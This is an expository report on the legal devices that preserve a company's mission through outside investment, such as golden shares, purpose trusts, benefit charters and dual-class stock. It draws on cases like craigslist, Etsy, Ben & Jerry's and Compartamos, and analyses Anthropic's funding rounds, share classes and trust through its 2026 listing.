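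A golden share lets its holder veto a short list of decisions and often carries no other rights. The British government kept golden shares in several companies it privatized in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce. A mission-driven company can give one to an independent organization, which can then block a sale or any attempt to remove the veto. The German search engine Ecosia gave one to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes this kind of ownership, in 2018.

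New funding rounds don't weaken a golden share, because its veto doesn't depend on what percentage of the company it represents. A golden share is also easier for investors to accept than full foundation control, since they can still elect the directors. But its holder can only block decisions. The holder could stop the vaccine company from selling itself to a drug maker that plans to triple prices, but couldn't stop the company's own directors from tripling them unless the veto covered price increases.

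A purpose trust can hold full control of a company. Its trustees own shares to pursue a stated purpose, and no private person is entitled to the benefits. In September 2022, the family of Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, transferred all of the company's voting shares, about 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which have no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends Patagonia's dividends on environmental causes. Patagonia was worth about $3 billion at the time. Using a trust and this type of nonprofit let the family avoid the 1969 limit on private foundations' holdings in a business.

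The family that owned Patagonia can't take the shares back, and no investor can outvote the trust. The main risk is the trustees. The family helps guide the trust, so for now Patagonia still depends partly on the same people, and the arrangement will face a harder test when none of them is involved. Unlike most startups, Patagonia was wholly owned by the family and didn't need outside money, so the family could give away control without asking investors.

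### Benefit charters

A public benefit corporation offers weaker protection because it doesn't change who holds the votes. Delaware requires the company to tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted the public benefit named in its charter. But the statute doesn't set how much weight directors should give that benefit when they balance it against other interests. Informed directors with no conflict of interest meet the balancing duty if a person of sound judgment could have approved their decision.

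Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that duty, so the vaccine company's patients couldn't sue if it stopped serving them. A shareholder who sued would have to pay lawyers, and enforcing the duty might reduce the value of their own shares.

It has also become easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware once required two thirds of the votes, but since 2020 a majority has been enough once the board proposes the change. The vaccine company's founder and first investor, with 34.9% of the votes between them under one vote per share, could have blocked the change under the old rule. Now they would need allies with another 15%. Because companies can leave this way, Fisch and Solomon question what benefit status adds in a listed company. Elon Musk's AI company xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by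 May 2024.

A company can write stricter rules into its own charter. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) read the charters of all 19 benefit corporations that had listed on a stock market, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. Some charters had several provisions that strengthened the company's commitment to its purpose, and others had none. Companies whose law firms had more experience with benefit corporations were more likely to include such provisions. Dammann concludes that weak charters may reflect inexperience more than insincerity, and advises regulators to wait before tightening the law. An early investor can act on this finding by asking for a two-thirds requirement while the first charter is still a draft.

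Ordinary venture investors seem willing to fund benefit corporations. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy*, found 295 Delaware benefit corporations that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019, including the shoe company Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade. The companies raised over $2.5 billion, much of it from traditional profit-seeking funds, in rounds slightly smaller than those of similar companies. Chen and Mezzanotti's later findings also suggest that the form doesn't deter investors.

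Investors may have funded these companies because they accept a real limit on profit, or because they saw that the limit is slight. Dorff and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They think benefit status was a secondary consideration for most investors, and note that the money went mainly to consumer businesses, where a public purpose can help to sell the product. They therefore take seriously the worry that some companies use the form as marketing. All 295 companies together raised half of what the vaccine company needs, so we can't tell from the study how investors would treat a benefit charter that kept them from making a much larger profit.

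### Comparing the devices

| Device | Who holds the power | How long it lasts | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-class shares | Holders of the high-vote class, usually founders | Often for as long as the founder keeps enough shares | Holders sell or convert their shares, a sunset clause takes effect, or the company is sold |
| Foundation ownership | A board that usually chooses its own successors | More than a century in the oldest cases | The foundation changes its charter with official approval, or the company fails |
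| Golden share | An independent holder, over listed decisions only | Indefinitely, whatever the company raises | The holder agrees to give it up, or the company fails |
| Purpose trust | Trustees | Indefinitely, though the best-known case dates from 2022 | The trust's own terms allow it, or a court steps in |
| Benefit charter | Directors, and the shareholders who elect them | Until most of the votes favor leaving | The board proposes the change and a majority approves |

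Early investors appear in the second column only where they hold high-vote shares. To keep influence of their own, they would have to negotiate for those shares, or for a say in choosing the trustees or the golden share's holder. If they give up that influence, they may get a company that keeps its mission after they have gone, and many would consider that a good trade.

Companies can also combine these arrangements, which affects how secure a benefit charter is. If a founder has 77% of the votes, the charter lasts only as long as the founder supports it. Under Anthropic's planned listing, trustees elect most of the board and the co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Patagonia is also a benefit corporation, but its trustees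 hold all the votes, so investors can't form a majority to remove the charter.

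## What happened to mission-driven firms after outside investment or sale

After an early investor sells its shares, a firm's mission depends largely on the buyer unless a trust or foundation protects it. The best evidence on how often buyers keep to the mission comes from impact funds, which invest for a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. Many of these funds expect a full market return, so not all are strictly mission-aligned investors, but researchers have little else to study.

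### What fund managers report

*Great Expectations*, a 2015 study by Jacob Gray and colleagues at the Wharton School, covered 53 impact funds that had made 557 investments. The fund managers had exited 42 companies that hadn't failed, and they said that 40 of those had kept their mission. According to ImpactAlpha's *Wharton*, no contract required the company to keep its mission in two thirds of these exits.

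That 95% survival rate is based only on what the managers believed. A manager who is raising money for another impact fund has a reason to say the mission survived, and may know little about what the buyer has done since. Cathy Clark, who directs an impact-investing program at Duke University, objected that the researchers hadn't tracked what each investment was supposed to achieve and whether that continued after the sale.

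The sales were also too recent to show whether the missions would last. Ben & Jerry's would have counted as a success by the same test for about twenty years after its sale. Ashburn, one of the Wharton team, warned that founders shouldn't expect a mission to last unless a binding contract protects it (Generocity, 2015).

Leaving out failed companies also raises the figure. The funds that sought market returns had 51 exits in total, and the 42 appear to be what remains after removing the failures. If so, 40 of 51 missions survived, or 78%.

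The researchers also found that, excluding failures, the market-rate exits earned 35.0% a year and those that kept their mission earned 33.5%. Almost all the companies are in both groups, so the gap of about 1.5 points doesn't show what keeping a mission costs. The few that dropped their missions seem to have done unusually well, but the sample is too small to tell whether dropping the mission was the reason. In The Wharton School's *New Wharton Research Shows “Doing Well While Doing Good” Is Viable*, Gray warns against applying the market-rate funds' results to impact investing in general.

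Impact Capital Managers and Morrison Foerster's *Alpha in Impact* (2023) covers 230 exits by 30 funds that sought market returns. ImpactAlpha reports that eight in ten met the investors' impact goals. A company could meet those goals until its investors sold and still change course a year later. Impact Capital Managers is also an association of impact funds, so it has an interest in showing that its members succeed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do impact investors walk their talk on delivering social impact?* describes a survey of 222 impact funds that found inconsistencies between what the funds claimed publicly about their social goals and how much attention they gave those goals internally.

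Many managers in the 2015 study said they didn't need contracts because they chose companies whose ordinary business does good. If a company sells solar power systems in Africa, for example, each sale helps both the mission and profits. This is a sensible way to choose investments, but it works only while the most profitable business also serves the mission. The solar company might later find that city customers are more profitable than the villages it set out to serve, and a new owner could abandon the villages without changing the product.

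### What the funds put in their contracts

Contracts are better evidence than managers' opinions because they show what a fund insisted on. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) examines 207 legal documents from 53 impact funds. Fifteen of the funds supplied 96 contracts with the companies they invested in.

| Term in the contract with the company | All 96 contracts | Funds seeking market returns (70) | Funds accepting lower returns (26) |
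|---|---|---|---|
| Fund can veto departures from the business plan | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| Someone measures the social or environmental benefit | 20% | 17% | 27% |
| Fund has a right to information about impact | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| Pay depends partly on impact | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Mission is locked in when the fund exits | 3% | 4% | 0% |

Only three of the 96 contracts tried to protect the mission after the fund sold its stake. The funds had more power while they were investors. Besides the vetoes, most contracts guaranteed them a board seat. Geczy and colleagues think the funds may have needed one because their voting stakes were small. But these rights end when the fund sells, and the typical fund had an initial life of ten years. Even before then, the funds in the 2015 study usually couldn't decide how a company would be sold, because in more than three quarters of companies impact investors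 lacked a majority of the board's votes.

The funds that would accept lower returns best fit the definition of mission-aligned investors, but only 46% of their 26 contracts with companies had any impact terms, compared with 70% for the market-rate funds. The funds accepting lower returns may have picked companies whose founders they trusted, or whose business made such terms seem unnecessary. Geczy and colleagues suggest that market-rate funds need stricter terms because the parties are more likely to want different things. However, the 26 contracts came from only six funds.

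Fund managers' pay gives them a reason not to ask for a mission lock. Only 9% of the funds tied managers' pay to impact, while most based it on financial results, as is usual. If a restriction deters even one bidder, the managers could lose money by insisting on it.

Some owners try to protect their firm's mission when they sell. According to Generocity, the owner of the White Dog Cafe in Philadelphia sold it under a contract that required the buyer to preserve certain business practices.

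Both Wharton studies drew on the same database, so they aren't independent. The researchers contacted 456 fund managers, and 85 completed the survey. Funds that shared their contracts looked much like those that only answered the survey, but this comparison excludes managers who didn't reply, and those with the most embarrassing experiences had the most reason not to reply.

### Craigslist and the shareholder who sold to a competitor

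In 2003, the classified-ads website craigslist had three shareholders, who were also its directors. Craig Newmark had founded it, Jim Buckmaster ran it, and Phillip Knowlton was a former employee. Nearly all the ads were free. From 2002, Knowlton pressed the other two to charge for more ads, and when they resisted, his lawyer wrote that Knowlton might sell his shares to a competitor.

In August 2004, eBay agreed to pay $32 million for Knowlton's 28.4% of craigslist, according to the judge who later tried the dispute (Chandler, 2010, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*). Knowlton received half the money, and Newmark and Buckmaster got $8 million each. The deal gave eBay vetoes over new shares, dividends and harmful charter changes. Newmark and Buckmaster kept 71.6% of the shares and agreed to vote each other onto the board.

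eBay hoped to buy the rest of the company eventually. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, joined craigslist's board and proposed working together abroad, but felt rebuffed and resigned in November 2005. eBay proposed at least three international joint ventures in the first year, and none went ahead.

The board seat gave eBay information about craigslist but not much influence. eBay staff passed craigslist's private financial figures to colleagues who were planning a rival site, Kijiji. The shareholders' agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist only if it gave up its vetoes, so it lost them when Kijiji opened in the United States in June 2007. But eBay kept its shares, and Newmark and Buckmaster couldn't persuade it to sell them.

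They decided to force eBay off the board. Craigslist used cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate. If a company elects n directors at once, a holder can be sure of choosing one with more than this share of the votes:

1 ÷ (n + 1)

With three directors, the threshold for winning a seat is 25% of the shares. eBay held 28.4%, so it could give one candidate 3 × 28.4 = 85.2 votes for every 100 shares in the company. The other two holders had 214.8 votes between them, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay's candidate would win a seat.

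In January 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster took three steps:

- They staggered the board elections, so that only one seat came up each year and the majority could win it every time.
- They offered each shareholder one new share for every five on which the holder gave craigslist the first chance to buy. They accepted their own offer, and eBay refused it. That diluted eBay to 24.9%, just below the level it needed.
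- They adopted a poison pill that stopped eBay from buying more shares or selling its whole stake to one buyer.

Chandler canceled the share issue and the poison pill but upheld the staggered board, which by itself was enough to keep eBay from choosing a director.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chancellor Chandler admired their wish to serve the public. But he ruled that because they had chosen an ordinary for-profit company and taken eBay's money, its directors couldn't use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejected maximizing shareholders' wealth. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing with craigslist.

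The ruling did not force craigslist to charge for its ads, and Chandler noted that Newmark and Buckmaster could preserve its culture as long as they held the majority. But they lost the ability to bind their successors, which Danish founders get by giving their shares to a foundation. Three years later, Delaware created the public benefit corporation, whose directors would have had a better argument.

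In 2015, eBay sold its stake back to craigslist as part of a settlement (Rao, 2015, *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle*). Knowlton's sale had made a large, impatient competitor a shareholder for eleven years, but eBay never got the votes to change the business.

### Etsy and the limits of a good reputation

When Omidyar left craigslist's board, eBay replaced him with Joshua Silverman. In May 2017, Silverman became chief executive of Etsy, whose board had just removed his predecessor.

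Etsy's early backers included venture firms such as Union Square Ventures, and little besides the company's reputation protected its mission. The nonprofit B Lab had approved Etsy's social and environmental practices and certified it as a B Corp, but B Lab can do no more than withdraw its certificate. Legally, Etsy was an ordinary corporation without high-vote shares, so after its 2015 listing anyone could buy enough votes to challenge the board.

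Two years after Etsy went public, its shares were trading well below the listing price of $16. The hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2%, publicly criticized Etsy's spending on the same day that Etsy announced a change of chief executive. Larger investors then disclosed stakes. By that summer, Etsy had announced plans to cut more than a fifth of its workforce. B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification, and Etsy let the certification lapse at the end of the year.

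Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures, a longtime director, became chair when Silverman took over. An early investor therefore still had a great deal of influence and helped oversee the change. Wilson's firm was an ordinary venture investor, so this isn't a case of an aligned investor changing sides. But it is a warning to founders who assume their first backers will defend the company as it was.

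People also disagree about whether the mission failed. Etsy had promised to help independent makers earn a living and to be an unusually generous and careful company. After 2017, the value of goods sold on the site grew several times over, which helped many sellers. But Etsy also raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% in 2018, and to 6.5% in 2022, when some sellers went on strike. Etsy clearly became a less generous and careful company, though it did better at helping makers than critics of the activist investors might have feared.

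Going public exposed Etsy to new shareholders, and its new chief executive adopted the policies they wanted. They might have left the company alone for years if the shares had done well.

### Ben & Jerry's and the contract that lasted two decades

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who started the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978, had far stronger protection. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement left an independent board in charge of the company's social mission and allowed its charitable work to continue. Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, calls these freedoms uncommon for an acquired company.

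In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to end its sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The decision upset some American investors and led to a wider dispute over who could speak for the brand. Ben & Jerry's and its independent directors later accused Unilever of suppressing the company's protests against the war in Gaza and its planned criticism of President Trump. They also accused Unilever of ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

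Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest that September. Magnum then introduced a code of conduct and term limits for the Ben & Jerry's board, and the limits counted years already served. Six of the eight board members left, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

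In August 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement didn't let the independent directors or the Ben & Jerry's Foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over who joins or leaves the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. The claims that survived in full concern the $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers promised in a 2022 settlement.

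The agreement gave the board responsibilities but, on this reading, little power to defend itself in court, because the directors would need to sue in the name of a company that Magnum owns. In 2000, the founders could have asked for a clause letting the directors enforce the whole agreement in their own names, or for a golden share held by someone outside the company. Unilever might have refused or offered a lower price.

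Within days of the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation. Cohen said the directors had been added improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The existing foundation had already warned in July that its work was at risk because its funding had been cut. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

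Magnum made its own accusations in a September court filing, claiming that Mittal had abused colleagues, appointed friends to the board and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal's lawyer called the claims part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. If the claims about money and appointments are true, they would be an example of the kind of weak oversight already noted at Danish foundations.

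The owner was winning by September 2026, though parts of the case continued. Selling the whole company put its mission at risk, but the contract protected the mission for two decades, until the board made a decision that angered some of the owner's investors. Greenfield's personal influence didn't make up for a lack of votes. After 47 years at the company, he decided that the most he could do was leave.

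### Compartamos and the nonprofits that kept control

The early backers of Compartamos, a Mexican bank that lends small sums mostly to poor women, still held a majority of its shares when it listed in April 2007. Compartamos began in 1990 as a nonprofit and moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000 so that it could raise more money. The original nonprofit kept the largest stake. The other main institutional shareholders were Accion, an American nonprofit, and the International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that invests in companies. Together the three owned about two thirds of the shares at the time of the listing, and managers and private Mexican investors owned most of the rest.

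At the listing, existing shareholders sold about 30% of Compartamos for roughly $450 million, none of which went to the bank or its borrowers. CGAP, a microfinance organization based at the World Bank that had given the bank an early grant, calculated that the shareholders' original $6 million had earned about 100% a year, compounded, for eight years. Accion had invested $1 million for a stake now worth around $270 million.

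The returns came from borrowers, who paid interest of around 100% a year including tax. On CGAP's figures, nearly a quarter of the bank's interest income was profit, or about 20 of the 86 in pre-tax interest that a woman owed on a loan of 100 held for a year. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, said that microcredit existed to fight moneylenders and that Compartamos had joined them.

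The bank's founders replied that its profits had paid for growth from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, and that high returns would draw other investors into lending to the poor. This is a reasonable defense of profits that the bank kept and lent out again, but a weaker one of selling shares at a price based on the expectation that borrowers would keep paying high rates for years.

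In a randomized trial published in 2015, the economists Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman tested whether Compartamos's loans left borrowers better off. They compared areas of northern Mexico where Compartamos began lending with similar areas where it didn't, and found modest benefits on average and little sign of harm. The loans don't seem to have ruined people, as the harshest critics feared, but they didn't lift many out of poverty either.

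The nonprofits could use their gains to help poor people elsewhere. This resembles Tallinn's plan to spend his returns from AI companies on safety work, except that the nonprofits' gains came from the people their mission was meant to help. An aligned investor that plans to give its profits away can persuade itself that almost any profit serves the mission. Board control doesn't protect against this, because the investor itself has the conflict of interest.

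The disputed interest rates also date from the years before the listing, when the nonprofit institutions had a majority and could have voted to lower them. The listing made the profits public and gave outside shareholders a reason to defend them, but the aligned holders had already made the decision critics objected to.

### Which surviving missions count as evidence

Many companies have kept their missions after taking outside money, though it is often hard to tell what that proves. *Alpha in Impact* profiles the exit of Vital Farms, which listed in 2020 as a public benefit corporation and kept selling eggs from pasture-raised hens. Its customers pay more for those eggs because of how the hens live. An investor who moved the hens into cages would ruin the business, so no one had to give up much profit to keep the mission.

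Craigslist is a better example, because eBay, an outside shareholder, wanted the money that the company was turning down. An eBay presentation from 2004 described craigslist's "tremendous untapped monetization potential", but the site kept most of its ads free. The evidence also comes from a trial in which lawyers for both sides examined witnesses for nine days and presented more than a thousand exhibits, so it doesn't rest on one side's account.

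Chandler regarded the free ads as a sales tactic, because they brought in the crowds that made employers and New York apartment brokers willing to pay. But craigslist could presumably have charged for ads in many more categories without losing its users, and Chandler accepted that Newmark and Buckmaster sincerely didn't want the company to maximize shareholders' wealth.

Craigslist probably kept its mission because it never needed eBay's money. It had about 34 employees, worked from an old house in San Francisco, and easily covered its costs. Newmark and Buckmaster could therefore ignore eBay, which owned 28% of the company, for years. Founders who are short of cash can't do that, even with the same voting power.

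### Comparing the turning points

| Company | Early holders' position when the test came | What did the damage | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Founder and chief executive held 71.6% | A former employee's sale of shares, which brought a long dispute | The founder and chief executive, despite losing most of the court case |
| Etsy | One early venture investor was still on the board | The listing, followed by a new chief executive | Shareholders who wanted higher profits |
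| Ben & Jerry's | Founders had sold all their votes | The sale of the company, followed by the removal of directors | The owner, as of September 2026 |
| Compartamos | Nonprofits and a development institution held about two thirds | The holders' own choice of high interest rates | The holders, who sold at a large profit |

Dilution in a funding round didn't decide the outcome in any of the four cases. Dilution mattered only at craigslist, where Newmark and Buckmaster diluted the outside shareholder's stake and the court reversed it. This suggests that early investors should consider which shareholders can sell, and to whom, at least as carefully as the size of each new round. A right of first refusal, which gives existing holders the first chance to buy, would help only if they had enough money to use it.

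But famous cases like these aren't representative, and they probably make dilution look less important than it is. Newspapers report lawsuits and dismissed chief executives, but they rarely report that a foundation's share of the votes fell from 12% to 11%. The four companies also raised far less than the billions that the largest startups need, so they had fewer of the huge rounds in which new investors might take over the board.

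Relying on famous cases also makes failure look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 mission-driven companies take outside money and 100 of them lose their missions. If reporters write about half of those failures but only 1% of the other 900 companies, readers will hear of 50 failures and nine successes. Failures would then make up about 85% of the well-known cases, even though the true rate was 10%.

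Fund managers' reports are biased in the opposite direction, so the true rate is probably higher than the 5% they gave Gray's team. Finding out how much higher would require following a large group of companies for a decade or more after their early investors leave, and recording what they do when keeping to the mission would cost them money.

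## Anthropic from its first investors to its stock market listing

Anthropic raised its first outside money in 2021 and listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. A mission-aligned investor led its first round, and later investors put in far more money than craigslist, Etsy, Ben & Jerry's or Compartamos ever raised. Anthropic is therefore a closer match for the vaccine company than those four companies are. But investors competed to fund Anthropic for most of those years, so its founders could get terms that most startups couldn't.

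### The first round and its director

Tallinn led the $124 million Series A round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has given large sums to AI safety, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit. James McClave and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, also invested. Not all of them were clearly mission-aligned. Schmidt has backed other AI companies too, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*.

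Luke Muehlhauser joined the board, as Tallinn had wanted. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by Moskovitz. At least two of the first investors therefore had someone on the board who shared their worries about AI, although, like any other director, he owed his duties to the company.

### The largest early investor had no votes

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied $500 million of the $580 million Series B round in 2022, four times what Anthropic raised in the whole of Series A. FTX's shares carried no votes, so it had no say in shareholder decisions, although its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to use his fortune to do good and might have seemed a natural ally for Tallinn and Moskovitz.

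FTX went bankrupt later that year. The people managing its bankruptcy had to raise money for its creditors, so they had no reason to care whether buyers shared Anthropic's mission. In 2024, they sold Anthropic shares to institutional buyers for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% of the company.

FTX's Anthropic shares carried no votes, so its collapse didn't change the balance of power among Anthropic's shareholders. If they had carried votes, the outcome could have been much worse for Anthropic. When Phillip Knowlton sold his craigslist shares, eBay got enough votes to choose a director.

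Selling the stake later would also have raised more money to give away. If later rounds had reduced the stake to 5%, it would have been worth about $48 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

### How quickly the Series A votes shrank

Series A initially made up all of Anthropic's preferred stock. By number of shares, its portion fell to 35.7% after Series B, 27.6% after Series C and about 13.5% after Series D. These figures include FTX's non-voting shares, so they understate the first investors' voting power.

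| After this round | Series A as a share of all preferred stock | Estimated share of voting preferred stock |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | 100% | 100% |
| Series B | 35.7% | 80% |
| Series C | 27.6% | 48% |
| Series D | about 13.5% | 17% |

The estimates in the last column assume that everyone in Series B paid the same price per share and that only FTX's shares had no votes. Series B created about 1.8 preferred shares for each one in Series A. FTX bought 86% of the Series B shares, which left about 0.25 voting shares for each Series A share, so Series A made up 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the voting preferred shares. Some Series C shares also had no votes, so the last two estimates are probably too low. Tallinn and some of the other first investors also bought into Series B, which would have given them more votes.

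The difference matters because Anthropic created its trust at the close of Series C. By total share count, the Series A holders could no longer have blocked a decision that needed two thirds of the preferred stock. But they held close to half of the voting shares, which would have been enough to block it if they acted together. They presumably supported the trust, or at least chose not to oppose it.

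Series D left the early investors with little formal power. Tallinn's remark that each stakeholder came to have less voice fits these numbers, although he was talking about the growing board.

### A seat for later investors and seats for the trust

Spark Capital, a venture firm, led the $450 million Series C round in May 2023, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Anthropic said at the time that it had created a board seat for investors in Series C and later rounds to fill. The Series A investors couldn't vote on that seat unless they bought shares in one of those rounds.

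The same charter changes gave the trust the right to elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Muehlhauser left the board in 2024, and the trust was responsible for filling his seat. The first investors' seat thus passed to a body they didn't control, while Spark kept a partner on the board.

By October 2026, the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, worked out from the charter who elected each director. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run the company. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi, and the trust elected the other four.

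Razavi's position as the investors' director once carried more power. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board. The version adopted in September 2026 dropped that rule. Her main remaining power under the charter was over some new share issues, such as employee stock plans, because other shareholders got protection against dilution if she didn't approve them. A separate, unpublished agreement with investors may have given her more.

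### The biggest rounds diluted investors least

Anthropic raised about $230 billion from its Series E to its listing. Dividing the money raised each time by the valuation gives a rough estimate of the share of the company it sold.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
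| Series G, early 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| Listing and private sale, November 2026 | $118 billion | $1.5 trillion | 7.9% |

An investor who held 1% before Series E and bought nothing more would have ended with about 0.69%. New shares for employees, and loans that investors later turned into shares, would have reduced that further. The $230 billion of new money reduced existing holders' percentage by less than a third, whereas Series B raised $580 million and cut the Series A investors' share of the preferred stock by almost two thirds.

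This supports the advice to use pro rata rights early, because by the time Anthropic was raising tens of billions of dollars, a mission-aligned investor had little ownership left to protect from dilution.

Few shareholders sold at the listing. Anthropic sold the public about 1.13 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and a group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that only about $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders.

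### Five classes of shares

The prospectus, first filed as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry no claim on the company's money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
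| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly strategic investors | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote covers most questions put to shareholders and elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The founders can decide all three elections with their single share. Preferred shareholders used to fill one of these seats, so outside investors can no longer choose any director against the founders' wishes.

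Ordinary dual-class shares lose votes when the founders sell them, but Class F doesn't work like that. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, less than 2% of the company, and has promised to give away 80% of their stake. The founders could do this and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that issuing more shares doesn't reduce that percentage either.

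Seven people share this power: the Amodei siblings, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them can decide how to use the vote. Four people who together own less than 8% of the company can therefore outvote everyone else. If the founders can't reach a majority, their vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the other shareholders decide.

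As Anthropic prepared for its stock market listing, it planned to give its founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The article's sources said the aim was to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September 2026 to approve the change. Any of the first investors who still held voting shares could have voted on it, but they probably didn't have enough votes to block it.

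Amazon and Google hold far more of the company. After the listing, Amazon had 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Like FTX before them, they put in more money than anyone else and got no general votes.

Amazon and Google's lack of votes slightly helps smaller holders. If they held the only non-voting shares, everyone else would own 72% of the company and share the 49.9% of the general vote that doesn't belong to the founders' special share. An early investor with 1% of the company in Class A would then have about 0.7% of the vote. But Class N shares generally turn into Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, the new owners could vote, and the early investor's portion of the 49.9% would shrink. None of this would change the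 result of a vote as long as the founders agree with each other.

Selling Anthropic or giving up its status as a public benefit corporation would normally require approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders have most of the shareholder votes. In practice, either change would need the support of the founders and at least some of the directors chosen by the trust.

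### Who can change or abolish the trust

Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees, but loops found no such rule in the charter in force just before the listing. Under that charter, the trust's special share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Any power to overrule the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

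Since the listing, the founders and employees appear to be the ones who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as giving them that power if they act together. This probably explains the Class E shares, which let employees vote on "specified protections" (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

If that reading is right, the listing moved the final say over the trust from investors to the people who work at Anthropic. That removes the danger that each new round would bring in more stockholders who wanted to overrule the trustees. But it gives a formal role to employees, many of whom have most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, which is the concern raised in the superstakeholder argument. Employees who joined for the mission might defend the trust better than investors would, but those who joined for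 the money might not.

Under the prospectus, the founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace all the directors they elect at once. If the trust's share passed to someone not bound by the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, so they would be a weak substitute for trustees who can dismiss directors.

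The trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed any number of times. They still choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, so she can learn about a proposed trustee in advance and raise objections, though the committee has no veto under the rules as Zinner describes them. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board.

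### Whether the trust uses its power

People who follow Anthropic closely agree that the trust can elect most of the board, but they disagree about whether that makes much difference. The employee who published conditions for quitting defended the trust in 2025, saying that Anthropic consults the trustees when it changes its main safety policy and that they get reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release. On this account, the trust is a backstop for the mission and shouldn't be expected to get involved in everyday management. The prospectus also says that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

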